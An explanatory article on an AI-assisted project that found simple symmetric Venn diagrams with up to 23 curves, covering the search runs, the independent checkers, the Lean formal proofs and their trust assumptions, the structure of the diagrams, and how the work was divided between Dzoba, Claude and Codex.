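The table lists the six diagrams in order of discovery, in US Eastern Daylight Time.

| Diagram | Starting point | Computer | Found | Time since launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | c6 at E = 184 | laptop | 5 October, about 22:46 | about 1 h 9 min |
| c25 | c6 at E = 92 | laptop | 6 October, 00:00 | 2 h 48 min |
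| c19 | c9 at E = 92 | laptop | 6 October, 02:15 | 7 h 13 min |
| c21 | a continuation of c6 at E = 46 | laptop | 6 October, 04:58 | 8 h 13 min |
| f4 | c6 at E = 46 | cloud | 6 October, 06:54 | 9 h 31 min |
| f6 | c6 at E = 92 | cloud | 6 October, 09:56 | 12 h 33 min |

Starting at a lower energy did not make a run finish sooner. The pilot run had the highest starting energy and took the least time, while c21 and f4 started only two defective orbits from the goal and took more than eight hours. The duration of the last step from E = 46 depends largely on chance.

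The energy went up as well as down. The c25 run reached 46 after 81 minutes, climbed back to 92 and then finished. The c19 run spent six hours between 92 and 184 before it first reached 46. The f4 run moved repeatedly between 46 and 92 and once went up to 138. The six short runs at T = 0.01 had no realistic chance of escaping a stalled drawing, because the program accepts almost no harmful moves at that temperature.

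The last drawings saved just before runs c25, c19, f4 and f6 finished each had two missing orbits and no duplicates. The missing orbits' labels were one digit apart in a suitable rotation, so one lens insertion could add both. The c21 drawing had two duplicated orbits and none missing. The duplicated orbits' labels were two digits apart and one of the copies was a bigon, which is consistent with a bigon removal as the final move. These final moves are inferred from the drawings because the program did not recover the moves. The pilot run saved no such drawing, so its last move is unknown.

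The six diagrams are all different, although five of them descend from c6. Even c25 and f6, which started from the same drawing but used different random choices, ended up different. The c25 and c19 diagrams, which come from different lineages, share about a tenth of their crossings.

### Did the slow ramp make the difference?

Dzoba's explanation is that duplicates near the poles blocked the search and that the slower ramp produced drawings without them. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger.

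The 32 continuations of c5 and c8 started from drawings with duplicates near the poles, and none finished in three days of running. Of the nine comparable continuations from c6 and c9, five finished within 13 hours. These continuations descend from only four lineages, so they are not independent trials, but the difference is too large to attribute to luck in the individual runs. In the melting test, one duplicate near a pole also survived every attempt to dislodge it.

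For the second part, the four lineages make a neat but very small comparison.

| Lineage | Starting diagram | Length of ramp | Duplicates near the poles at low energy | Diagrams found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c5 | adjusted | 8 days | yes | 0 |
| c8 | standard | 8 days | yes | 0 |
| c6 | adjusted | 12 days | no | 5 |
| c9 | standard | 12 days | no | 1 |

The choice of starting diagram does not explain which lineages succeeded, because each starting diagram led to one success and one failure. The two successful lineages were the two with the longer ramps, but with four lineages this would happen by chance one time in six.

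The 112 fresh starts with a four-day ramp support the same conclusion. None had reached an energy below 138 by 6 October, by which time they would have finished cooling if they kept to schedule, whereas c6 and c9 both reached 92 before they finished cooling. However, the fresh starts had spent at most about a day at the final temperature when Dzoba recorded their energies, and some may have improved later.

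A slower ramp does not always help. In the 19-curve search, three of six runs with a 12-hour ramp followed by a period at λ = 1 finished, compared with two of six similar runs with a 36-hour ramp. Lengthening the ramp may help only up to some point that depends on the size of the diagram. If so, 12 hours could be long enough at 19 curves and eight days too short at 23.

A slower ramp may help because regions with many arcs are easiest to rearrange while λ is low, and any awkward duplicate that remains when λ nears 1 is likely to stay. The slower ramp gives the program more time to deal with these duplicates before then. To test this, one could run several ramps of each length with different random choices and count the duplicates near the poles at the end. At eight to twelve days per run, that would take a lot of computing, and Dzoba needed only one success to settle whether a 23-curve diagram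 exists.

### After 23 curves

Nobody appears to have published a 29-curve diagram, or a proof that simple symmetric diagrams exist for every prime, by early December 2026. Four of the six diagrams came from a single 16-core laptop, although Chip.pl's *Matematyczne wzory zamieniły się w dzieła sztuki. Tak zachwyca nowa technologia* (2026) suggested that 23 curves might need far more computing power than 19. The wider campaign used up to four cloud computers at once, with about 170 virtual processors between them.

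A 29-curve diagram, the next size up, has about 51 times as many orbits as a 23-curve one. If memory grows in proportion, Codex's version of the program would need roughly 56 GB, which would fit in the 128 GB laptop Dzoba used. Time is the harder problem. From 19 to 23 curves, the number of orbits rose 13-fold, and the successful ramps became 8 to 24 times as long. If ramp length grew in proportion to the number of orbits, twelve days at 23 curves would become about 20 months at 29.

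## How the diagrams were checked

Claude wrote the original search program, and Codex rewrote it for 23 curves. For each of the 22 diagrams, the program reported that the energy had reached zero. That report is weak evidence on its own, because a mistake in how either version counts labels or carries out a move could produce a false success. The search ends by writing out a certificate, which lists all the squares in the dual map. A separate program can test that list without using the energy, the moves or the random choices that led to it.

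The c6 lineage ran for about two weeks before it led to a 23-curve diagram, but checking one such diagram takes ten to twelve minutes. Factoring is similar, since finding the factors of a very large number can take months, but anyone can confirm them with one multiplication. A bug in the search can waste computing time or produce a certificate that fails, but it cannot make a faulty certificate pass a sound checker.

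Anyone can recheck the diagrams, because Dzoba has published all the certificates and checking programs, along with the programs' output and a checksum for each certificate. (A checksum is a short code computed from a file's contents, so a changed file no longer matches it.) The run logs are not public, so the success rates and running times of the searches are known only from Dzoba's account.

### What the checkers recompute

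A checker reads the list of squares and tests whether it meets the conditions of Proposition 1. Any list that meets them describes a simple symmetric Venn diagram. The table gives the totals the checker must find.

| Quantity | 17 curves | 19 curves | 23 curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, each occurring exactly once | 131,072 | 524,288 | 8,388,608 |
| Edges, each in exactly two squares | 262,140 | 1,048,572 | 16,777,212 |
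| Squares, each with two curves that cross | 131,070 | 524,286 | 8,388,606 |
| Points − edges + squares | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Closed cycles, one for each curve | 17 | 19 | 23 |

The checker also tests the remaining conditions: that the squares around every point form a ring, that the regions inside each curve are connected to one another, that the regions outside it are too, and that the diagram is symmetric.

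Some of these tests overlap. Each square has four edges and each edge belongs to two squares, so there must be twice as many edges as squares. The fourth row of the table then follows from the numbers of labels and squares. The connection tests are still needed to prove that the surface is a sphere, because a sphere and a separate ring doughnut also add up to 2 + 0 = 2. If the map were in two pieces, the regions inside some curve, or those outside it, would be in two pieces as well, so a connection test would fail.

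The whole check takes seconds for 17 and 19 curves. The published checker took 610 to 734 seconds on each of the six 23-curve certificates, a little over an hour in total. Its memory use peaked at 20.0 to 22.5 GB.

Two independently written programs accept all 22 certificates. One is in C++ and uses a "half-edge" structure, which stores each edge as two halves pointing in opposite directions. The other is in Python and treats each certificate as a set of squares. The same programming error is unlikely to appear in both, but both come from Dzoba's project, so a misunderstanding of the definition could affect both.

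### Checks that covered only some of the diagrams

Two more programs examined the search's saved drawings instead of the exported certificates. One was written after the two main checkers and shares no code with either. Codex wrote the other to inspect the 23-curve drawings. It rebuilds the full map from the saved file, counts its parts and looks for missing or duplicated labels.

| Program | 17 curves (4 diagrams) | 19 curves (12) | 23 curves (6) |
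|---|---|---|---|
| C++ checker | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Python checker | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Later checker, on saved drawings | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Codex's inspector, on saved drawings | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The later checker did not cover the three newest 19-curve diagrams, and the inspector did not cover f6, the last of the 23-curve diagrams.

The inspector's result for the 23-curve diagram c25 had to be corrected because the script that ran the inspector treated every orbit of regions as having 23 members. Each of the two poles forms its own orbit, so the correct count is 364,722 orbits of 23 regions plus 2 for the poles. Dzoba reports that the recorded result was reassessed without running the inspector again.

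All six 23-curve drawings also passed when reloaded in the original search program, which checked whether the compact drawings from Codex's version expand into complete ones. This check is less independent than the others because it uses the search's own code.

### Grimes's proof for 17 curves

Even a perfect checker can only verify facts about a list of labels. Proposition 1 connects the list to curves in the plane, but Dzoba's paper only sketches its proof. Justin Grimes closed this gap for one 17-curve diagram with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs.

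Grimes worked only from the definitions and did not have access to the search code or know how Dzoba's project had found the diagram. A misunderstanding shared by the project's own checkers would therefore not automatically carry over to the proof.

Grimes's theorem concerns 17 curves that the proof constructs from the certificate. In plain words, it states that:

- each curve is a closed loop in the ordinary plane that never crosses itself;
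- a rigid rotation by 1/17 of a full turn carries the curves to one another;
- each of the 131,072 combinations of inside and outside forms one region, within which a path joins any two points;
- no point lies on three curves;
- wherever two curves meet, they cross instead of just touching.

The proof's contribution is clearest in the second item. A checker can confirm that shifting the labels leaves the list unchanged, but that symmetry of labels does not by itself provide curves whose shapes match after a rotation. That also requires drawing one slice so that its two edges fit together and showing that the rotated copies join into closed loops, which Grimes's proof does with exact curves.

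For this step, the proof uses two more sets of finite data, the "meridian" and "sector" certificates. A meridian is a line from one pole to the other, and a sector is the slice between two neighbouring meridians. A computer can build the whole proof from scratch in under an hour.

### Is it the right theorem?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because 0 is a natural number in Lean and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

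Someone who knows Lean therefore has to read the definitions behind a theorem. For some results this is a large job. Xena estimates that the definitions needed to state one formal version of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines. The Venn theorem is about closed curves, rotations and connected regions, which are more elementary. The theorems for 17, 19 and 23 curves also share one definition of a simple symmetric Venn diagram, called SimpleRotationalVenn, so a reader has to check it only once.

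### Adapting the proof to 19 and 23 curves

Codex adapted Grimes's proof to one 19-curve diagram. It changed the constants that depend on the number of curves, generated new meridian and sector data, and reused the topology library that supports the geometric part unchanged. The 19-curve version builds in twenty minutes.

The 23-curve version, for the diagram c25, took four attempts:

| Attempt | Result |
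|---|---|
| 1 | passed all the finite checks and generated the meridian and sector data, then reached its memory limit of 16 GiB |
| 2 | reached Lean's effort limit in the meridian part |
| 3 | reached the effort limit in the sector part |
| 4 | completed the proof, with a memory limit of 64 GiB |

Lean measures effort in "heartbeats" and normally stops a step that uses too many, which prevents a faulty proof from running forever. Codex removed this limit for the two theorems and combined seven conditions on the sectors into one computation. Neither change affects the theorem's statement or what the finite checks test. The three failures came from limits on memory and effort, and none revealed a fault in the diagram.

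The successful build finished at 11:03 on 6 October, about eleven hours after the search found c25. It contains no "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in a Lean proof.

Codex's versions call for more caution than a proof someone has read line by line. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends checking unreviewed AI-generated proofs, like deliberately misleading ones, with a tool called comparator, which tests whether the code proves exactly the intended statement. Dzoba reports completed builds and lists of the assumptions behind each proof, but no comparator run. The close match with Grimes's original lowers the risk, since a reader can compare the versions and examine only the differences.

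### What native_decide adds to the assumptions

Lean normally passes every step of a proof to its kernel, a small program that applies the rules of logic. This would be impractical for millions of labels and squares, so the proofs use a technique called reflection. The author writes a function that performs a test and returns true or false, and proves once, in the ordinary way, that "true" implies the desired property. After that, Lean only has to run the function.

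For the three-circle diagram, such a function might check the six squares and confirm that all eight labels appear. The kernel could do that calculation itself. For larger calculations, Lean has a command called native_decide, which translates the function into machine code and runs it. If the function returns true, Lean adds that result to the proof as an axiom, a statement the kernel accepts without proof.

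This is a common way to handle large computations. *PBLean* (Szeider, 2026) uses it to import proofs about systems of yes-or-no variables into Lean. Some of those proofs have tens of thousands of steps, and writing out every step for the kernel would exhaust the computer's memory.

The 17- and 19-curve proofs each rely on twenty native_decide computations, and the 23-curve proof relies on fifteen. All three also use Lean's three standard axioms, as does much ordinary mathematics in Lean. Each computation appears separately in a proof's list of axioms because of a change Joachim Breitner announced in *Heads up* (2026). Previously, Lean used the same general axioms for all such computations, so the list did not show how many a proof contained.

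Anyone who accepts the Venn proofs therefore has to trust Lean's compiler, which produces the machine code, and its runtime, the code that the compiled program uses while it runs. These are much larger than the kernel. In *ofReduceBool and all that*, Mario Carneiro (2025) pointed out that the compiler also accepts extensions, which can replace a function's definition with different code for speed. If the replacement does not match the definition, native_decide can accept a false result.

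Rute (2025) gave a working example with a function that reads Lean's heartbeat counter. The function's mathematical definition requires it to return the same answer whenever it is given the same number. The compiled version returns a different answer on a second call because the count has risen. Rute used native_decide to prove that the two answers differ and ordinary reasoning to prove that they are equal, then used this contradiction to prove a false statement.

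A function that only compares labels doesn't need to read such a counter, and someone reading the code could look for this kind of trick. An ordinary compiler bug would be harder to notice.

Additional kernels do not remove this risk. After bugs were found in Lean's official kernel in August, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), by Lean's creator Leonardo de Moura, reported that Lean comes with four other kernels. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written kernels in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to occur in another. These kernels can recheck the logical part of the Venn proofs, but they cannot repeat the native_decide computations because they receive only an axiom giving the answer.

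Some large formal proofs do not need this shortcut. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* reports that the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that every kernel accepted it.

The C++ and Python checkers make the evidence for the Venn diagrams less dependent on Lean's compiler. They test the labels, edges and squares without it, so a bug in the compiler could not have affected their results. They do not test the meridian and sector data, which only Lean's compiled code checks. An error in that data would invalidate the formal proof, but the certificate would still describe a Venn diagram by Proposition 1, which does not use the data.

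### The nineteen diagrams without a formal proof

Three of the 22 diagrams have formal proofs, one at each size. One example of each size is enough to establish that simple symmetric diagrams with 17, 19 and 23 curves exist.

The correctness of the other nineteen diagrams depends on the two main checkers and Proposition 1. Thirteen of them also passed one of the additional checks on saved drawings. The remaining six have neither a formal proof nor such a check: two with 17 curves, three with 19 and one with 23. The total of 22 also depends on these nineteen certificates, and on separate tests that no two diagrams are the same. If one of the nineteen turned out to be faulty, the total would fall, but the record would remain at 23 curves.

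## The shape of the new diagrams

Knowing which regions are neighbours is enough to show that none of the new diagrams can have convex curves, and to measure how far their regions lie from the outside.

### Summits and hollows

The outside region has rank 0, the region inside all n curves has rank n, and rank changes by one across each arc. In a monotone diagram, every region except these two poles has neighbours of both higher and lower rank. In the new diagrams, some regions other than the poles have only lower-ranked neighbours, and others have only higher-ranked ones.

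Dzoba counts these regions by orbit, leaving out the poles. In the first 19-curve diagram, 3,590 of the 27,594 orbits (13%) consist of summits or hollows, for a total of 68,210 regions. In each of the six 23-curve diagrams, between 52,279 and 52,742 of the 364,722 orbits do (about 14%). The 17-curve diagrams are similar.

A diagram with even one extra summit or hollow cannot be drawn with convex curves. If all the curves were convex, a straight ray from a point P inside all of them would cross each curve exactly once, on its way out. Every region other than the poles contains a point whose ray from P misses all the points where curves cross each other. Moving away from P along this ray, one can only leave curves, so the first arc leads to a region of rank one lower. Moving towards P, one can only enter curves, so the first arc leads to a region of rank one higher. Every region other than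 the poles would therefore have both a lower and a higher neighbour. Redrawing the curves does not change which regions are neighbours, so it cannot remove an extra summit or hollow.

*Convex Drawings of Intersecting Families of Simple Closed Curves* (Bultena, Grünbaum and Ruskey, 1999) proves the converse for Venn diagrams and for any other family of closed curves that all contain a common region.

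The 13% figure understates how far the first 19-curve diagram is from monotone, because every extra summit or hollow also requires a "pass" somewhere else. On a walk around a region's boundary, the neighbours may switch between higher and lower. Around a summit or hollow there are no switches, around an ordinary region there are two, and around a pass there are four or more. The four regions at a crossing have ranks k, k + 1, k + 1 and k + 2. The two regions of rank k + 1 each have a switch there, and the other two do not. The total number of switches is therefore twice the number of crossings:

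2 × (2^n − 2) = 2 × 2^n − 4.

This is four short of two per region, because the two poles have no switches. Any additional summit or hollow also has none, so two extra switches must appear in other regions to make up for it. The first 19-curve diagram must therefore have 68,210 passes, counting a region with six switches as two passes, and so on. A monotone diagram has no passes. The 13% does not include passes, because they have both higher and lower neighbours.

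The earlier crossing-sequence searches could not have found non-monotone diagrams. Large size does not explain why the new diagrams are non-monotone. When Dzoba ran the search at 11 curves, all 200 diagrams it found were non-monotone, although more than 200,000 monotone diagrams of that size are known. All 11 diagrams with 13 curves were also non-monotone. If even 2% of the diagrams the search produces at 11 curves were monotone, 200 runs would have had a 98% chance of finding at least one.

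### One sector, seventeen times

For 17 curves, each sector contains 7,710 crossings. Apart from the poles, it also contains one region from each orbit, counting the pieces of a region cut by the sector's edge as one region. *A New Rose* calls such a set of regions a cluster.

Dzoba illustrates this by "unrolling" a 17-curve diagram into seventeen rows, one for each sector. Every row shows the same pattern of crossings, but the colours of the curves shift by one position from each row to the next. Bending the row around the centre seventeen times gives the whole diagram.

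All 17 curves pass through every sector, because each goes around the centre. Their paths within a sector are all different, but the rotation carries each curve's piece in one sector to the next curve's piece in the next sector. The 17 pieces in a single sector are therefore copies of the 17 pieces that make up one whole curve. Each sector has 7,710 crossings, and each crossing lies on two curves, so the pieces in one sector pass through crossings 2 × 7,710 = 15,420 times, the same number as a complete curve does.

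### How many sides the regions have

The degree of a region is the number of arcs on its boundary. In the first 19-curve diagram, more than nine in ten regions have degree three, four or five.

| Degree | Regions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 187,340 | 35.7% |
| 4 | 199,120 | 38.0% |
| 5 | 98,686 | 18.8% |
| 6 to 16 | 39,140 | 7.5% |
| 19 | 2 (the poles) | less than 0.001% |

All simple diagrams with n curves have the same average number of sides per region. They have 2^(n+1) − 4 arcs, and each arc borders two of the 2^n regions, so the average is 4 − 8/2^n, just below 4. Regions with more than four sides must therefore balance the three-sided ones. In this diagram, the regions with 6 to 16 sides must average about 6.3 sides.

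The 23-curve diagrams have nearly the same share of three-sided regions, between 35.0% and 35.2% in the five for which Codex counted the degrees.

Symmetry determines some of the degrees. The outside region borders at least one curve, and the rotation carries that curve to all the others, so the region borders every curve. A curve in a Venn diagram can border a region only once, so the outside region has n sides, and so does the region inside all the curves. The regions of rank 1 form a single orbit, so they all have the same degree, and the same is true of the regions of rank n − 1. In the first 19-curve diagram, the regions in both orbits have degree 11.

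Diagrams without symmetry are less constrained. Brenner and colleagues call a diagram "exposed" if its outside region borders every curve. Under their convention for counting diagrams, 267,510 of the 3,430,404 simple six-curve diagrams (about 8%) cannot be made exposed. They cite a construction by Chilakamarri, Hamburger and Pippert that gives, for any number of curves, a diagram in which no region has more than five sides. A symmetric diagram with seven or more curves cannot have this property because of its poles.

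### How deep the regions lie

The depth of a region is the smallest number of arcs one must cross to reach it from the outside. Codex measured the depth of every region in the 23-curve diagram c25 with a breadth-first search. The search marks the neighbours of the outside region as depth 1, their unmarked neighbours as depth 2, and so on until every region is marked.

In a monotone diagram, a region's depth equals its rank. Each step changes the rank by one, so a region of rank k is at least k steps from the outside. In such a diagram, k steps are also enough, because every region of rank one or more has a neighbour of lower rank to move to. The last column of the table can therefore be calculated from the number of labels of each rank.

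| Depth | c25 | Any monotone 23-curve diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 22.11 | 11.5 |
| 90th percentile | 31 | 15 |
| 99th percentile | 37 | 17 |
| Maximum | 51 | 23 |

In c25, 42.34% of the regions are deeper than any region of a monotone diagram could be, although only 14% are summits or hollows. A hollow can affect many regions around it, because a path that always goes down may reach the hollow and be able to continue only by going up.

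The 115 deepest regions form five orbits and have ranks 9, 11 and 13. A 51-step route from the outside to one of rank 9 enters curves 30 times and leaves them 21 times. The region inside all 23 curves is much shallower. Its depth is 23, the minimum possible, so there is a route from the outside to the centre that enters each curve once and never leaves one.

### A disk with regions of equal area

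The maximum depth limits how compact the regions can be in one kind of drawing. Suppose that c25's 8,388,607 bounded regions each have area a and together fill a disk of radius r without overlapping. Let δ be the greatest distance between any two points in the same region.

The centre of the disk lies in some region, at most 51 steps from the outside. One can therefore travel from the centre to the edge of the disk through at most 51 regions, going in a straight line from the point where one enters each region to the point where one leaves it. None of these lines is longer than δ, and the edge is at distance r, so

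r ≤ 51δ.

The area of the disk gives πr² = 8,388,607a, so r is about 1,634√a. Hence

δ ≥ 1,634√a / 51 ≈ 32.04√a.

A round region of area a has a diameter of about 1.13√a, so at least one region must be about 28 times as long as a round one of the same area. A straight strip with that length and area would be roughly a thousand times as long as it is wide.

The bound is stronger if the disk-shaped drawing is rotationally symmetric. The disk's centre then lies in the region inside all the curves, which is only 23 steps from the outside, so δ is at least 1,634√a / 23, or about 71√a. The same bound holds for any monotone 23-curve diagram in a disk, symmetric or not, because none of its regions is deeper than 23. The unusual depth of c25's regions makes the bound weaker. Long regions are unavoidable because a disk made of millions of compact regions would be more than a thousand regions across,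 but every region is within a few dozen steps of the outside.

The argument does not rule out an equal-area drawing of c25. Chow and Ruskey's *Area Proportional Drawings of Intersecting Families of Simple Closed Curves* gives an algorithm that draws any monotone Venn diagram with its regions in chosen proportions, including equal ones. The algorithm does not cover c25, but it shows that a diagram can have an equal-area drawing even if a disk-shaped one would need very long regions.

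The result also depends on the outline. If the regions fill a regular 23-sided polygon instead of a disk, the bound is 31.94√a. In some other shape, such as a star with long, narrow points, every part of the drawing might be close to the edge, and the argument would have to be redone using the distances in that shape. Even in a disk, the result guarantees only one long region, and the others could be compact.

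### Telling the diagrams apart

Two different certificates can describe the same diagram. Turning the diagram shifts the digits of its labels cyclically, reflecting it reverses their order, and exchanging its inside and outside swaps zeros and ones. Together these operations give 4n relabellings for a diagram with n curves, which is 68 for 17 curves, 76 for 19 and 92 for 23.

To compare the diagrams, a program applies every relabelling to each certificate, sorts each resulting list of squares and computes its checksum. The smallest checksum is the diagram's canonical form. Certificates that differ only by one of these relabellings have the same canonical form, so diagrams with different canonical forms are different. All the canonical forms within each size differ. Cyclic shifts leave a symmetric diagram's list unchanged, so each certificate has at most four distinct lists.

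Degree counts give a second way to tell five of the 23-curve diagrams apart. Renumbering the curves in any order, not just in one of the 92 ways, leaves the number of regions of each degree unchanged. Codex found that no two of the five diagrams have the same counts. For example, c25 has 2,951,107 three-sided regions and c19 has 2,950,003. Nobody has counted the degrees for the sixth diagram, f6, so only its canonical form distinguishes it from the others.

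The twelve 19-curve diagrams are not all independent finds. Among the first nine, the closest pair shares about 97.6% of the 524,286 crossings in each diagram, and each has 12,730 that the other lacks. Both come from a group of six that descend from one saved state of the search. Three of the nine came from separate runs that began with the resolved 2004 diagram, and each shares only about a tenth of its crossings with any of the others.

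At 23 curves, c25 and c19 share about a tenth of their crossings (827,149). Each crossing corresponds to a square of the 23-dimensional cube, and each diagram uses only 1.6% of those squares, so this is still about six times the overlap expected if the squares were chosen at random. The diagrams' nearly identical starting drawings may explain some of the excess.

The smaller sizes give a better idea of how many diagrams there are to find. The 200 runs at 11 curves produced 200 different diagrams, even after allowing for rotations, reflections and exchanges of the poles. If the search could find only 5,000 such diagrams, 200 runs would avoid a repeat at most about 2% of the time, so there are probably many more.

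## How Dzoba and two AI systems divided the work

Dzoba credits most of the technical work to Claude and Codex in a disclosure at the end of the paper. Dzoba, a software engineer and not a mathematician, set the goals, steered the work and supplied the computers. The table arranges the disclosure by task.

| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Setting goals and strategy, deciding what to pursue or abandon | Dzoba |
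| Encoding diagrams as dual maps for the search | Claude |
| Building the starting drawings from the 2004 construction | Codex |
| Designing and writing the search | Claude (Codex identified the need for bigon moves) |
| Finding out why the 19-curve search stalled | Claude (Codex wrote programs that helped) |
| Rewriting the search program for 23 curves | Codex |
| Running the searches | Claude (Codex ran the test that found the pilot diagram) |
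| Approving launches and stops | Dzoba |
| Formal proofs in Lean | Grimes for 17 curves, Codex for 19 and 23 |
| Drafting the paper | Claude |
| Responsibility for the content | Dzoba |

Broadly, Codex built tools and Claude decided how to use them. During the 23-curve search, Claude managed the laptop and cloud runs day to day, set their schedules, chose which saved drawings to continue from and kept a dated log of every launch and stop. Claude also counted duplicates, which revealed the pattern near the poles.

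### The diagnosis at 19 curves

The 19-curve search shows Claude's contribution in the most detail. The program that had found the 17-curve diagrams failed at first with 19 curves. Every series of runs that came close stopped with the label {0, 3, 4} still duplicated. The two copies shared a neighbour, and each had six to nine arcs, too many for a triangle flip, so targeted proposals that landed on them did nothing.

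Claude worked this out from the records of the runs. The 17-curve search had begun with a similar duplicate but happened to gradually reduce it.

Claude then added a new kind of proposal. When a targeted proposal selects a duplicate region with more than three arcs, the program now tries to remove an arc, either by flipping a three-sided neighbour or by inserting a lens on one of the region's arcs. Both are ordinary moves under the usual acceptance rule, and only the choice of where to make them is new.

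Two test runs started from a saved drawing with E = 38 (two defective orbits). A 25-minute run with the new proposals eliminated the extra copy of {0, 3, 4}, and a 45-minute run without them did not. The runs also used different values of λ, 0.35 and 0.30, so the proposals may not account for the whole difference.

A three-hour ramp then brought the drawing back to E = 38, this time with two missing orbits and no duplicates. Eight runs continued from there with λ held at 1, and five of them finished, taking between 4 seconds and 6.5 hours. Another sixteen runs lowered λ and raised it again, and only one finished. The six successful runs produced half of the twelve 19-curve diagrams.

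The stuck duplicate was not the whole explanation, however. Relative to the size of the diagram, none of the early 19-curve runs had been as long as the successful 17-curve runs, and the longest was still improving when it ended. Longer runs from the original starting drawing help to separate the two causes:

| Use of the new proposals | Ramp | Runs | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 36 hours | 20 | 1 |
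| on 3 in 10 suitable occasions | 36 hours | 6 | 2 |
| on every suitable occasion, at a higher temperature | 36 hours | 6 | 0 |
| on 3 in 10 suitable occasions | 12 hours, then λ held at 1 | 6 | 3 |

One run succeeded without the new proposals, so they were not necessary. Among the 36-hour runs, two of the six that used the proposals moderately succeeded, compared with one of the twenty that did not use them, but that difference could easily be luck. Across the 12-hour and 36-hour runs combined, five of the 12 with moderate use succeeded. This is better evidence that the proposals helped, although the 12-hour runs also spent a larger share of their time at λ = 1, where most of the successes came. Claude's diagnosis therefore looks largely right, but the early runs were also too short.

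### Dzoba's decisions and help from outside

Dzoba decided which sizes to attempt and when to give up on an approach. At 23 curves, Dzoba continued through two weeks without a diagram. The disclosure gives less detail about individual choices. Claude probably proposed the change to a twelve-day ramp, since it set the schedules and Dzoba approved the launches, but Dzoba does not say who made that decision.

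Three people outside the project also helped. Justin Grimes wrote the formal proof for 17 curves. Dzoba thanks Carla Savage, one of the three mathematicians behind the 2004 construction, for "her kind reply". Khalegh Mamakani, who held the previous record with Frank Ruskey, encouraged the project from its first day and advised on how to present the work.

Dzoba does not say when Mamakani pointed out that the earlier searches had excluded non-monotone diagrams, so the remark may have influenced the search or only helped to explain its success afterwards. Either way, the search would have reached non-monotone drawings without anyone planning it, because the program's moves do not keep a drawing monotone and its energy does not depend on whether a drawing is monotone.

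These replies are friendly but do not review the result. No specialist in Venn diagrams appears to have published an assessment of the new diagrams by early December 2026.

### The forum

Chip.pl reported on 25 October that Dzoba set up a forum where Claude Fable and GPT-6 Astra could exchange ideas, and asked them to develop an algorithm together. By their own account, Dzoba probably would not have attempted the project without AI.

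The October version of the paper doesn't mention the forum or that remark, and it names Claude and Codex without giving model versions. The two accounts are compatible, since Codex is OpenAI's coding agent and could have been running GPT-6 Astra. But Chip.pl cites only the paper as its source, so it is unclear where these extra details came from.

The accounts also differ slightly in emphasis. Chip.pl reports that the two models devised the algorithm jointly, whereas the paper credits Claude with the design and Codex with one important addition. Work on a forum could be divided either way, and only the forum's messages would show how much each system took from the other.

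### What the project cost

The project used one laptop, an Apple M4 Max. By Dzoba's count, the 17- and 19-curve work took five days and the 23-curve work took another sixteen.

For the 19-curve runs, Dzoba also rented cloud computers with up to 24 virtual processors each. No more than about a hundred processors ran at once, no machine ran for longer than two days, and the total bill was under $500.

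Dzoba does not say how much the 23-curve runs cost, though they used more computing. Two of the rented machines, with 56 virtual processors each, began the 112 fresh starts on 29 September. If they ran without a break until 6 October, they used about 19,000 processor-hours without producing a diagram. A machine with only four virtual processors found both 23-curve diagrams that came from the cloud.

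The full cost is unknown because Dzoba does not give the price of using Claude and Codex or the hours of human work. The AI systems wrote nearly all the code, so using them could account for a substantial part of the total.

### Older ideas and new ones

Several of the main ideas came from earlier mathematicians and physicists: the 2004 starting diagram and its dual map, the local moves and the Metropolis rule. Letting a search temporarily break a rule under a penalty, and gradually raising that penalty, are also standard techniques in optimisation.

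Dzoba credits Claude with combining these parts into a search that tolerates duplicates. The proposals aimed at many-sided duplicates are a more specific invention, made in response to one observed failure. Codex mainly contributed a faster program and a 23-curve starting drawing with fewer awkward duplicates.

Claude's search did not use crosscut symmetry, the most distinctive idea in *A New Rose*, so it differed from the 2012 method in more than scale.

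The AI systems' contribution was substantial but fairly conventional. Applied mathematicians often combine a known construction, known moves and a known search rule, then work out why the combination fails. Here an AI system designed the combination, which settled three cases that had been open for years.

### How well the account can be checked

The only account of how the work was divided comes from the participants. Claude drafted the paper, so it presumably drafted the description of its own role, and Dzoba took responsibility for the final text. The long list of failed runs and the correction of an error in one of the checks suggest a careful account, but they do not show who had which idea.

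The published search code cannot settle this either, because it would not show whether Dzoba made a short, well-timed remark, such as a suggestion to let labels repeat. The run logs and dated records of the 23-curve campaign would confirm when each run started and stopped, but Dzoba has kept them private. The most useful evidence would be the conversations between Dzoba and the two systems, which are not among the published files Dzoba lists.

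Who wrote the program does not affect whether the certificates are valid, but it matters for judging what AI systems can do with little help. The division of work is unclear because "under the author's direction" could describe anything from a few approvals a day to constant technical guidance.

Dzoba presents the disclosure as in the spirit of the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, and interprets that spirit as calling for a full account of what the AI systems did. By the summer, Hulick (2026) had already described, in *An AI math breakthrough sparks calls for new guardrails*, a correct AI result on an Erdős problem that challenged mathematicians' norms for checking proofs, crediting ideas and keeping research open to everyone.

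Dzoba's project does well on the first of these norms. Its disclosure about credit is detailed but unconfirmed, and its record on openness is mixed because the logs are private.

### Two other records from 2026

Claude also had a part in two other mathematical records that summer, with different amounts of human involvement.

One concerns elliptic curves, which have equations of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B. Number theorists study the points on such a curve whose coordinates are both fractions. A line through two of these points usually meets the curve at a third, so known points produce new ones. The rank of the curve is the number of independent points, meaning points that can't be produced from each other. The record rank was at least 28 from 2006 and at least 29 from 2024.

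Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the cryptographer Ava Howell then used Claude to find a curve of rank at least 30 and another of rank at least 31. Spider's Web's *Matematycy bili ten rekord latami. Claude potrzebował kilku dni* (2026) dates the finds to 20 and 23 August. According to Bischoff, in *Anthropic’s AI steals mathematicians’ record for most complicated curve*, their prompt was relatively simple, but both know the field well and they used an internal, non-public version of Claude. Dzoba had less specialist knowledge than either of them and was involved for much longer.

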